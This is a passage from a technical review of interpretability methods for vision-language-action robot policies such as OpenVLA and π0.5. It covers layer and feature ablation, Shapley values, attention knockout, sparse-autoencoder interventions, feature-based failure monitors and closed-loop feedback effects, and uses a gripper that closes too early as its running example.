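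Zeroing any of five layers also reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to about 0%, but the instruction was empty in these runs too. On LIBERO-Goal, the policy mostly fails without an instruction anyway, so the result is weak evidence about the layers. On LIBERO-Object, it hardly needs an instruction, so the zeroing must account for nearly all the failures.

### When one part can replace another

If removing a part changes nothing, the policy might not use it, or another part might do the same job. Neuroscientists face this problem in lesion studies, which infer what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do after it is damaged. Aharonov and colleagues (2003) studied the problem in small neural networks that had evolved to control simulated agents. They removed several units at a time and estimated each unit's contribution from all the results together. These estimates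 predicted the effects of multiple lesions better than estimates from single lesions did. Keinan and colleagues (2004) proposed measuring contributions with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing the result of a group's work among its members.

Let $v(S)$ be the outcome when only the units in the set $S$ are active. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is the average change in the outcome when it joins the others, over all the orders in which $n$ units can be switched on:

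$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ units. Suppose a gripper closes too early because of two units, X and Y, either of which is enough to trigger the closing command. Let $v = 1$ if the gripper closes early. Then $v(\varnothing) = 0$, while $v(\{X\})$, $v(\{Y\})$ and $v(\{X,Y\})$ are all 1. Removing X alone changes nothing, because Y still closes the gripper, and the reverse is also true. An investigator who removed one unit at a time would clear both. The Shapley value of X averages its effect when it comes first and when it comes second:

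$$\phi_X = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{X\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{X,Y\}) - v(\{Y\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

By symmetry, Y also gets one half.

However, two units that only trigger the early closing together would get one half each as well. In that case removing either one fixes the gripper, whereas with redundant units the repair has to cover both. The interaction

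$$v(\{X,Y\}) - v(\{X\}) - v(\{Y\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

distinguishes the two cases. It is −1 when either unit is enough and +1 when both are necessary.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 18 layers of π0.5's action expert can be removed in 262,144 combinations, and running 20 rollouts of each would require more than five million in total. An investigator can instead estimate Shapley values from a random sample of removal orders, or test only pairs of suspected layers.

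When part of a network is removed, other parts can also change their outputs to compensate. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found this in a language model and called it the Hydra effect. When they ablated one attention layer, a later layer partly made up for the loss. This can happen because later layers read the residual stream, which holds the running total of earlier contributions, and can respond when one is missing. For example, suppose layer A adds 3 to a signal for closing the gripper, and layer B then adds 1. If B adds 3 whenever A's contribution is missing, removing A lowers the total only from 4 to 3. Holding B at its original output while removing A would lower the total by 3, which is A's full direct effect. A robot can also compensate through its environment, such as by trying again after the arm misses a grasp.

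### Blocking attention

Tokens exchange information through attention. Each token assigns weights to the tokens available to it, and the weights add up to one. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, block selected links between tokens, a method called attention knockout. They add a mask $M$ to the scores from which the network computes the weights:

$$\mathrm{Attn} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V.$$

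$Q$ and $K$ give a score for each pair of tokens, $V$ holds the information to pass on, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Where $M$ is $-\infty$, the weight becomes zero, and the softmax rescales the other weights to add up to one. If the blocked tokens had 90% of the weight, the others get ten times their usual weight, which can disrupt the policy even if the blocked tokens held nothing useful.

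Information can also bypass a block in one layer by passing through its neighbours, so Shi and colleagues blocked groups of three, five or seven neighbouring layers as well as all layers at once. These are the success rates for π0.5 with links blocked in all layers, over 200 episodes per suite:

| Blocked links in π0.5 | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
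| From images to the action expert | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| From text to the action expert | 96.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 39.0% |
| Between images and text | 11.5% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Between images and text, and from text to the action expert | 10.5% | 46.0% | 70.5% | 71.5% |

The action expert in π0.5 clearly needs access to the image tokens. It seems to need the text tokens much less, but π0.5 may still use the instruction, which can also reach the expert through the image tokens. Blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success on LIBERO-Goal to 11.5%, about what a policy would achieve by always carrying out the same one of the ten tasks.

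The LIBERO-Long results show that a failure can be misleading. Blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success to zero, but also blocking the expert's access to the text raised it to 71.5%. The policy can't have needed the exchange for those successes. The failure probably occurred because text tokens that had received nothing from the images were in an unusual state and disrupted the expert's processing.

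Blocking all text from π0.5's expert reduced performance by about 14 percentage points on average, but blocking only the instruction's words reduced it by 1.3. The remaining text tokens mark the start of the text and a line break. They may hold a copy of the instruction, or blocking them may disrupt the attention weights.

OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every task when Shi and colleagues blocked access to the prompt during action generation. Blocking access to the images left success rates between 1% and 44%. In OpenVLA the prompt comes after the image tokens and can carry information from them, so this result doesn't show that words matter more than images. Shi and colleagues present knockout as a test of which links a policy needs under one particular intervention, and caution against equating the failures it causes with those that occur naturally.

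### Writing an SAE's output back into the policy

Removing an SAE feature means running the SAE inside the policy. At each step the SAE converts an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$. The investigator changes the list to $z'$, and the SAE's decoder, $\mathrm{Dec}$, turns it back into an activation. There are two common ways to put the result back:

$$h' = \mathrm{Dec}(z') \quad \text{(replacement)},$$

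$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z) \quad \text{(difference)}.$$

Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction discards everything the SAE fails to capture, even when no feature is removed. The difference method keeps that part and leaves the activation unchanged if $z' = z$, so any change in behaviour comes from the removed feature.

To find out how much replacement costs by itself, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, ran policies on reconstructed activations without removing any features. They compared success with the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the fraction of variance explained:

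$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, but success fell from 68% to zero. At the last layer of π0.5's action expert, an SAE that explained only 95.9% left success at 97%, about its normal level.

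FVE adds up errors over all directions, so an error in a direction that varies little barely changes it, even if the gripper command depends on that direction. OpenVLA is also especially sensitive to small errors because they can move a command into the wrong bin, and each action token affects the ones after it. Jin and colleagues found that failed rollouts typically ended in near-zero actions. The robot stopped, so its cameras kept recording the same scene and the policy didn't start moving it again. Grant and colleagues also found that SAEs reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0% at every layer except the last, whereas OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous actions, still succeeded in 99.2% of rollouts.

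Grant and colleagues trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the action expert in π0.5, one on each of its 50 tokens separately and the other on the average of all 50. When they replaced the expert's activations with the output of the SAE trained on the average, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though that SAE explained more than 95% of the variance. With the per-token SAE, the success rate was 81.3%.

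The averaged SAE gives all 50 tokens the same reconstruction, so the expert can no longer distinguish approaching the bowl from grasping or releasing it. Its high score probably measures how well it reconstructs the average, not the differences between tokens that averaging removes. OpenVLA's layer 16 is therefore the clearer example of a good reconstruction that ruins behaviour.

Per-token SAEs also lose information if they use too few features. In a smaller test on two layers of π0.5, success was 45% with 32 features active at a time and 85% with 128, which is close to the normal rate.

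The way of writing back can reverse the conclusion about averaging. In single tests with averaged SAEs, replacement gave success rates of 0% for OpenVLA-OFT, 2% for GR00T N1.5 and 3.3% for X-VLA. Adding the SAE's change to the original activations instead gave 73.3%, 82% and 100%. Grant and colleagues state that this choice makes no difference for per-token SAEs, which implies that they added the gap between the SAE's output and its input:

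$$h_i' = h_i + \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(\bar{h})) - \bar{h},$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of token $i$, $\bar{h}$ is now the average over the tokens, and $\mathrm{Enc}$ computes the feature strengths. This formula preserves all the differences between tokens. The recovery suggests that losing those differences caused the failures.

It also casts doubt on Grant and colleagues' broader conclusion that averaging suits some architectures, which they base on X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 succeeding in 80% and 83% of rollouts with averaged SAEs. They state that these runs used replacement, but their single tests of replacement gave rates close to zero. If the higher figures came from the other method, the policies may not differ in this respect. There is no result for π0.5 with the other method.

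### Removing one feature at a time

Grant and colleagues used the difference method for their feature ablations. They chose features associated with a concept, such as "open" or "bowl", removed them one at a time, and measured success on a task. They tested about 15,000 combinations of concept and task. Removing a feature had no effect in 92% of combinations for OpenVLA-OFT, 82% for X-VLA, 59% for GR00T N1.5, 54% for π0.5 and 28% for SmolVLA.

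Part of this spread may be due to chance. A policy that succeeds in two thirds of its rollouts will rarely have the same success rate in two small batches, even if nobody changes anything. OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA, which normally succeed in about 95% of rollouts, have the largest shares without an effect, and SmolVLA, which normally succeeds in 67%, has the smallest.

In most layers of π0.5's action expert and GR00T N1.5's action module, at least 40% of single removals lowered success by 50 percentage points or more. The share was below 10% in almost every layer of the other three policies. The choice of feature also matters. On LIBERO-Object, removing π0.5 features associated with a concept left success at 93%, while removing features that track its motor commands lowered success by 14 percentage points.

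Grant and colleagues attribute the harmless removals to redundancy, with several features representing each concept. This is plausible, but removing a feature that the policy never uses would also be harmless. An investigator can distinguish the two explanations by removing several features together.

Jin and colleagues removed features from π0.5's vision-language model. At layer 0, removing one random feature lowered success by 0.7 points on average. Removing 16 random features together lowered it by about 45 points on average, and by 90 points on LIBERO-Goal. If the effects had added up, the loss would have been about 11 points. The features may therefore be redundant, although removing 16 at once also makes the activation much more unusual. At layer 16, the same test had almost no effect, probably because the change had few remaining layers through which to reach the action expert.

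### Features tied to moments in a task

Testing thousands of features with complete rollouts is too expensive, so an investigator has to choose which to remove. Jin and colleagues look for features that change at recognisable moments, such as a grasp or a release:

1. Find keyframes in the path of the robot's hand. These are the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stay close to the whole path. Most rollouts have between four and seven.
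2. Group similar keyframes from different rollouts of the same task, using the camera images, the hand's position, the gripper command and how far the rollout has progressed. Groups that occur in at least half of the rollouts count as events.
3. Compare each feature's strength around a keyframe with three patterns: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down.
4. Average the scores over keyframes, rollouts and events, and select the features that score highest.

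For a keyframe at step $t$, the score for a pattern $q$ is

$$s = \max\!\Big(0,\; \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5} q(\delta)\, z_{t+\delta}\Big),$$

where $z_{t+\delta}$ is the feature's strength $\delta$ steps from the keyframe. Each pattern averages zero, so a feature that is always strong but never changes scores nothing. A "gripper closes next" feature would match the step up. The method can miss events that leave the hand's path unchanged, such as an object slipping from the fingers.

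Jin and colleagues removed the selected features one at a time and compared the resulting success rates with those from removing features that were most active near events, most active overall, or chosen at random. The ranges for π0.5 cover four layers in each part of the network.

| Removed feature | OpenVLA, layer 31 | π0.5 vision-language model | π0.5 action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 97% | 96% |
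| Changes at events | 48.8% | 94–96% | 0–15% |
| Most active near events | 63.8% | 95–97% | 0% |
| Most active overall | 63.5% | 94–97% | 0% |
| Random | 68.7% | 96% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, the event features mattered more than the others. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from completing its task, so whether a feature was linked to events made little difference.

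A feature tied to an event in one task isn't necessarily specific to that task. Jin and colleagues took features tied to events in LIBERO-Long and suppressed them both in the task they came from and in a different one. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. With a milder suppression in π0.5's action expert, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. These features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share.

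Some of the damage may come from the size of the change. In another test on π0.5's action expert, weakening a selected SAE feature to 60% of its strength lowered success from 99% to 77%. Equally large changes along directions found without an SAE lowered it to between 79.5% and 90.5%, so the SAE feature had only a slightly larger effect than the most damaging alternative.

Removing a feature completely can also make a policy seem more sensitive to the feature's exact strength than it is. The robot put a bowl on the stove in 29 of 30 attempts with one feature in π0.5's action expert at half strength, but never succeeded with that feature at zero. Testing several strengths is therefore more informative than testing only zero.

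Removal can also be limited to part of a rollout. Jin and colleagues selected starting positions from which π0.5 had succeeded and suppressed one event feature per task. Success was 17% when they suppressed it throughout, 71% when they suppressed it only in the last 30 steps, and 84% when only in the last 10. Suppressing it for 30 steps earlier in the rollout gave 58%, but they had chosen the period when the feature was most active, so the lower rate may not be due to timing. Grant and colleagues found that GR00T N1.5 was most sensitive to removal early in a rollout. Removing features only in the early part lowered success by 30 points, as much as removing them throughout, compared with 14 points for the middle or late part.

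If a gripper closes too early, the investigator should suppress the suspected feature only until the hand reaches the bowl, so that the gripper can still close at the right time.

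## Naming the internal features that change before a failure

An investigator has to find a suspicious feature before suppressing it, and the SAE for a single layer can have more than 16,000 features. Ahmed and colleagues developed MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis) to narrow the search. MIND names some of a policy's features, monitors them during each rollout, raises an alarm when they depart from their usual pattern, and lists the concepts that contributed most to the alarm. For the gripper that closes short of the bowl, the list should show whether the error was in the policy's estimate of the bowl's position or in the timing of its command to close.

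### Matching features to recorded facts

MIND starts with an SAE trained on individual token activations from both successful and failed rollouts. Treating each token separately keeps different kinds of information apart. A feature that fires at an action token can represent the coming movement, and one that fires at an image token can represent the object in that part of the picture.

Before looking at any feature, the researchers write a fixed list of concepts, which are facts they can check in a recording. State concepts describe the robot and the scene, such as "bowl grasped". Decision concepts describe the policy's next command, such as "gripper closes next". For simulated recordings, the simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true in it.

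Let $F_i$ be the set of activations on which feature $i$ fires, and $X_c$ the set on which concept $c$ is true. Two numbers measure how well they match:

$$P = \frac{|F_i \cap X_c|}{|F_i|}, \qquad R = \frac{|F_i \cap X_c|}{|X_c|}.$$

Precision is how often the concept is true when the feature fires. Recall is how often the feature fires when the concept is true. A concept qualifies as a name if precision is at least 90%, recall is at least 5% and the feature has fired at least 50 times. If several qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. For example, suppose a feature fires 200 times, the gripper closes next in 190 of those cases, and it closes next in 1,000 cases overall. Precision is 95% and recall is 19%, so "gripper closes next" qualifies.

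With thousands of features and dozens of concepts, some pairs will match by chance, so the researchers retested every name on new rollouts. For OpenVLA, they chose names using nine tasks from each LIBERO suite and 12 starting positions per task. They applied the same thresholds to eight new starting positions and to the tenth task. Depending on the suite, 15 to 31 features kept a decision name at the new starting positions and 13 to 28 kept a state name. Individual neurons, random directions and an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no names that passed the retest, so the features' names are unlikely to be chance matches.

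The low threshold for recall is a weakness. A feature can be named "bowl grasped" and still be inactive in 19 of every 20 frames in which the robot holds the bowl, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy has not detected the grasp. Several features can share a name and together cover more frames, but MIND doesn't require this. A feature that fires in only one of the nine tasks could also have a recall of about 11%, which is enough for it to be named, and only the retest on the tenth task guards against that.

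### Memorised and general features

Most features in VLAs may fire in only one task. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) classified most SAE features as memorised, meaning that they respond to a particular rollout, scene or narrow variant of a task. The share was 97% in the vision-language model of π0.5 when the policy was trained on LIBERO, and 89% when it was trained on DROID, a larger and more varied set of demonstrations on real robots. In OpenVLA it was 99.6%.

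Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised and fitted a formula to classify the rest. For LIBERO, the formula is

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The share of rollouts in which the feature fires is $c$. The other three numbers are averages over those rollouts: how many times the feature comes on ($o$), its peak strength ($a$), and how long it stays on each time as a fraction of the rollout ($r$).

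The formula classified all 30 examples correctly, even when each was left out of the fit in turn. This was an easy test because the researchers had excluded ambiguous features and had labelled the rest using some of the same statistics as the formula. The formula is also strict, because it counts a feature that comes on exactly once in every rollout ($o = c = 1$) as memorised unless its peak strength is above about 1. A feature for the final release of an object could easily fall into this group.

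Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features comes from Swann and colleagues' method. They say Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens in a frame before training the SAE, and relied on people to name features by looking at the rollouts where those features fired. Ahmed and colleagues report finding many general features when they kept the tokens separate and named features by a fixed rule.

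Their own figures support this only in part. In OpenVLA, between 28 and 59 of 16,384 features (at most 0.4%) kept a decision or state name, and Swann and colleagues classified 0.4% as general. For π0.5, about 12% of the features in MIND received a name, well above the 3% that Swann and colleagues counted as general after training on LIBERO. But the two percentages measure different things, since the list of concepts may omit something general that a feature tracks, and a named feature may still be specific to one task. The ablations in MIND also don't include an SAE trained on averaged tokens, so it is unclear how much averaging contributes to the disagreement. Both sets of results are consistent with a policy in which most features are narrow and a small minority are general enough to monitor.

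### Clamping named features

Ahmed and colleagues test whether the policy acts through a decision feature by clamping the feature at 1.5 times its greatest strength in training, at every step of a rollout. They then count the steps in which the robot's action matches the feature's name.

On OpenVLA, they clamped one feature for each of 14 motion concepts, using the task that MIND had not seen. For 12 of the 14, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Clamping one feature for moving up raised the share from 14% to 100%, and after 20 steps the hand was 22 cm from where it would otherwise have been. Random directions of the same size, and other features clamped to the same multiple, never raised the share by more than eight percentage points. The two weaker results were both for moving down, but clamping several features together raised the share to 100%.

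This is strong evidence that these features can control the arm's direction. However, all 14 concepts involve moving or turning the hand, and none involves closing the gripper, which is the decision in question when the robot grasps too early. Clamping a feature above its normal maximum also doesn't show how much it affects the movement at ordinary strength.

On π0.5, the features had the opposite effect. Clamping a feature named for movement in the positive $x$ direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features raised it to 48%. The researchers also calculated which change in the activation would increase each movement. All nine named features they checked pointed slightly against that change, and so did linear probes trained on the same decisions, including the decision to close the gripper. Suppressing the closing feature to prevent an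 early grasp could therefore make the gripper close sooner.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions. Flow matching suggests a more specific explanation, though they haven't tested it. At each step, the action expert receives a partly finished chunk $A^{\tau}$ and predicts the direction from the noise to the finished chunk. Rearranging the formula for $A^{\tau}$ gives this direction as

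$$A - \epsilon = \frac{A - A^{\tau}}{1-\tau}.$$

If the partly finished chunk already moves further in the positive $x$ direction, the expert has less movement left to add. A feature that encodes the chunk's current state would predict the final movement well, because the two are similar. But strengthening that feature would make the expert add less movement, as if the chunk already had enough. On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that more than half of the variance in the expert's activations at the last step came from a copy of the action it was producing.

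### Other ways to steer a policy

Häon and colleagues name parts of the network without an SAE or any recordings of the robot. They use the feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum of fixed vectors $w_i$ with strengths $f_i(x)$ that depend on the input:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

Researchers translate each internal vector into the words it makes most likely, collect the vectors associated with a word such as "slow", and fix their strengths. In OpenVLA, "fast" vectors made the simulated hand move 28% further on average than "slow" ones.

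Häon and colleagues used π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, on a real arm. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" resembled the unmodified policy. In the speed test, the arm always executed the unmodified policy's actions while the researchers compared what the other versions would have done, so the test was not closed-loop. They also warn that a group of vectors can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Words alone can't distinguish these, which is a good reason to name features by recorded facts, as MIND does.

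Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with two features they considered general, trying each on three tasks. They added each feature's direction to every token in one layer of the vision-language model from the tenth step on. The first feature normally fires when the gripper is above an object before a grasp. When they steered with it, the arm approached the object and hovered there without picking it up. When they steered with the second, a feature for carrying, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

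Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from a chosen quantity, such as the height of the hand, and train a linear probe to read it:

$$\hat{\xi} = W^{\top}x + b.$$

Here $x$ is the average activation over all tokens. If the reading exceeds an upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, they add

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

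to every token. This is the smallest change that brings the reading back to the limit. If the reading is already within bounds, they change nothing.

On a real robot, the unmodified π0.5 picked up a mug of coffee by the handle in 14% of 50 trials and put a finger in the coffee in the rest. A modified prompt raised this to 46%, and the intervention raised it to 74%. In simulation, Buurmeijer and colleagues also tried the word-based vectors of Häon and colleagues. These kept the hand below an upper limit in about 74% of rollouts but never kept it above a lower limit. This closely resembles the earlier trials, in which "low" worked and "high" did not.

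Buurmeijer and colleagues changed π0.5's vision-language model, not its action expert, and the robot moved in the intended direction. This fits the idea that the reversal in MIND comes from the partly finished chunk, which only the action expert receives. The evidence on OpenVLA is less settled. Their conference abstract describes OpenVLA's action-related features as poorly linearly separable, but their revised paper reports that linear probes recover some information about actions from every policy tested.

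An engineer can use these methods to change a behaviour without knowing what caused it. If changing an activation makes π0.5 grasp the mug by the handle, that activation influences the grasp, but the original tendency to grasp the rim may have come from the camera image, the prompt or the training data.

### Raising an alarm

While the robot works, MIND keeps five numbers for each named feature. One records whether the feature is on now. Three give the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on, and the fifth measures how often it has switched on or off over the last 16. The failure score is a weighted sum of all these numbers, $z_t$:

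$$s_t = w^{\top} z_t + w_0.$$

The weights come from a logistic regression that separates frames of successful rollouts from frames of failed ones. For a failed rollout, MIND uses only the frames after the failure begins. The failure begins when the robot drops the object for the last time, or when 90% of successful rollouts have reached a stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever is earlier. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful rollouts used for fitting would trigger the alarm.

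MIND is compared with a dense monitor, which uses the full activation instead of named features. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed rollout higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Policy and tasks | Named features | Dense monitor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
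| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

For π0.5 in simulation, the monitor that uses only named features and the dense monitor have effectively the same score. At the chosen thresholds, the named-feature monitor caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, compared with 95% and 6% for the dense monitor. Its median alarm also came earlier, 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. So restricting the monitor to named features reduces detection little, if at all. However, the 0.991 score came from a decision-tree version of the monitor, not the weighted sum above.

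On the real robot, both monitors' results are consistent with guessing. Each task had only eight successful attempts. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with about 65% in OpenVLA's simulated failures. The best variants of MIND reached 0.84 on the stove task and 0.70 on the cups. The researchers had fixed the variants in advance, but reporting the best of several still makes the result look better than reporting a single preselected variant would.

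Simpler probes can also predict failures. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes on the action expert of π0.5 to read movement direction and gripper state. The direction probe's confidence was the best predictor of failure, and the gripper probes were weaker. An uncertain direction could lead to a failure, but the uncertainty could also result from one, since a robot that has already missed a bowl may produce activations that are hard to read.

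In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed rollouts, a probe at layer 16 distinguished the steps just before a failure from much earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. Measuring how much the policy's actions varied under small image changes did no better than chance. But they fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks and starting positions, so it may have learned to recognize the late stage of those rollouts. When they shifted the image instead of covering it, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

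With the image unaltered, the probe still gave 3.32 warnings per rollout. Some may have been justified, since the policy often fails with an unaltered image. The threshold is the more likely cause of the warnings, because Mahato and Ren set it so that 5% of individual steps would exceed it, and a long rollout has many steps. MIND's threshold is much stricter, allowing false alarms in 5% of whole rollouts. Mahato and Ren state that detecting an approaching failure from the activations does not locate its mechanism.

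### Splitting the alarm into concepts

Because the score is a weighted sum, MIND can divide it exactly among its inputs. If $\bar{z}$ is the average of $z_t$ over successful frames and $\bar{s}$ the corresponding score, then

$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j).$$

Each term is the difference between one number and its usual value, multiplied by its weight. Adding the terms for all features that share a name gives that concept's contribution. The monitor with the best result on π0.5 uses a decision tree, and this exact division doesn't apply to decision trees, so its alarms need to be explained another way.

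Suppose the feature for "gripper closes next" is usually on in 10% of recent frames but is now on in 60%. With a weight of 2, it adds $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ to the score. Suppose also that "bowl grasped", which has a weight of −1.6, is usually on in half of the frames but has stayed off. It adds $-1.6 \times (-0.5) = 0.8$, so a feature can raise the score by staying off.

In the early-grasp example, MIND reports an early decision to close because the closing feature comes on while the "near the bowl" feature stays off. If the policy had misjudged the distance, "near the bowl" should have come on too early.

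The closing feature will probably be on whenever the gripper is about to close, whichever explanation is right, so the diagnosis depends on the "near the bowl" feature having stayed off. That evidence is weak because, with a recall threshold of 5%, the feature might have stayed off even if the policy did represent the bowl as near. The naming rule also favours features that fire when the gripper really is near the bowl. A feature that followed the policy's mistaken estimates would fire at the wrong times, and might not be given that name if the policy made many such mistakes.

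In an actual OpenVLA failure, the largest contribution, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but had turned off. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% and a forward movement 13%. No feature for a grasped bowl became active. A language model used this record to write a note, which included the statement that the policy had decided to close the gripper five times.

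### How often the diagnosis is right

Ahmed and colleagues checked the notes by comparing the failure type in each one, such as an object never grasped, with what the simulator recorded. The type was correct for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the monitor separated failures from successes almost perfectly, the type was correct for only 2 of 19. For π0.5 in simulation, it was correct for a third of the detected failures.

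Ahmed and colleagues blame the errors on the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages needed to tell some failures apart. The language model is not the main problem, because a mechanical rule applied to the same records got 16 of the 48 OpenVLA failures right, and the model usually kept the rule's answer, which its prompt included. They also report that 85 to 89% of the model's answers about events such as grasping and placing matched the record on OpenVLA, so the notes mostly describe the features correctly, but the features can still give a wrong picture of the failure.

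On the real robot, the researchers could determine the type for 8 of the 11 stove failures, and the note was right for 3 of those 8. It often reported that the robot had grasped the lid but not placed it when the robot had never grasped it, because features for holding the lid fired briefly even when the hand was empty. On the cup task, the note gave the right type for 4 of 10 failures but labeled at most 2 of the 8 successful attempts as normal.

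Even if the failure type were correct, we would learn little about the cause from it, because anyone watching the robot could see that it never grasped the lid. It is harder to establish that the policy decided too early rather than misjudged the distance. The simulator doesn't record which of these happened, so we can't use it to check the note.

### Why a contribution is not a cause

A feature can contribute to an alarm because the failure changed it. MIND learns its weights from frames after the failure has begun, and in the OpenVLA example the alarm sounded 32 steps after the failure began. A robot that misses a bowl often tries again, so some of the five decisions to close the gripper were probably responses to the first miss.

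A shared cause can have the same effect. If someone has knocked the camera, the hand may miss the bowl, so the "bowl grasped" feature stays off and the closing feature switches on repeatedly. Both changes raise the score, but the knocked camera caused the failure. The weights can also mislead when two features usually fire together, because the regression can give most of the weight to either one without predicting any worse. Refitting the monitor on resampled data usually left the top concept among the three with the largest weights. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that the top concept causes failures, because a symptom that appears in every failure would rank just as consistently.

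Clamping a feature at high strength, in rollouts chosen for the test, shows that the feature can affect what the robot does, but not that it was responsible for what the robot did in the rollout that set off the alarm. The researchers clamped only decision features, so they have not tested whether the "near the bowl" feature affects when the gripper closes.

To test the early-closure diagnosis, an investigator would need to replay the failed rollout and hold the closing feature at its usual level, not an extreme one, until the hand reached the bowl. Raising the "near the bowl" feature in successful rollouts would show whether a mistaken estimate can also trigger an early closure. For π0.5, the investigator would first need to establish which way each feature pushes the action.

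Ahmed and colleagues did not run any of their clamps on the physical robot, and they list a closed-loop check there as future work. The names of that robot's features are based on recordings alone, and the reversal on π0.5 in simulation is a reason not to assume that the names predict what an intervention will do.

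## How feedback hides or enlarges the effect of an intervention

Suppose an investigator replays the missed grasp and holds the "gripper closes next" feature at its usual level for a single step. The gripper stays open at that step, but the feature may come back at the next one and the arm may still miss the bowl. Feedback can also enlarge a small effect. A patch that moves the hand by a few millimetres may take the bowl out of the wrist camera's view and ruin an attempt that would have succeeded.

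### Immediate and total effects

The immediate effect of an intervention is the change in the policy's action while the observation stays the same. If the intervention sets an activation $z_t$ to $z'$, the immediate effect is

$$\Delta a_t = \pi(o_t;\, z_t \leftarrow z') - \pi(o_t).$$

The total effect is the change in the outcome once the robot has carried out the altered action and the rollout has run to its end. With the failure predicate $\varphi$, the original rollout $\tau$ and the altered rollout $\tau'$, it is

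$$\varphi(\tau') - \varphi(\tau),$$

which is −1 if the intervention prevents the failure and 0 if it makes no difference.

Ko points out that a component affects the failure directly through the action and indirectly through the environment, since each action affects later observations. In his hypothetical example, a robot drives towards a person, and a one-step patch produces full braking but delays the dangerous approach by only a tenth of a second. The apple-and-banana patches and the speed test by Häon and colleagues measured only immediate effects.

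### The same fault in two loops

Let $x$ be the hand's distance from where it should be, and let each action $u$ shift it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -0.5\,x_t + 0.1.$$

The policy removes half of the offset at every step, but a constant fault adds 0.1. Starting from zero, the offset rises to 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and settles at 0.2, where the correction of −0.1 cancels the fault. The action is then zero, as it would be for a policy without the fault that had reached its target.

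The same policy can be written as $u_t = -0.5\,(x_t - 0.2)$, which describes a policy with unbiased commands whose estimate of the target is off by 0.2. These two faults produce identical behaviour, so an investigator cannot distinguish them from logs of positions and actions and would have to look inside the network.

In a second loop, existing offsets grow by a fifth at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + 0.1.$$

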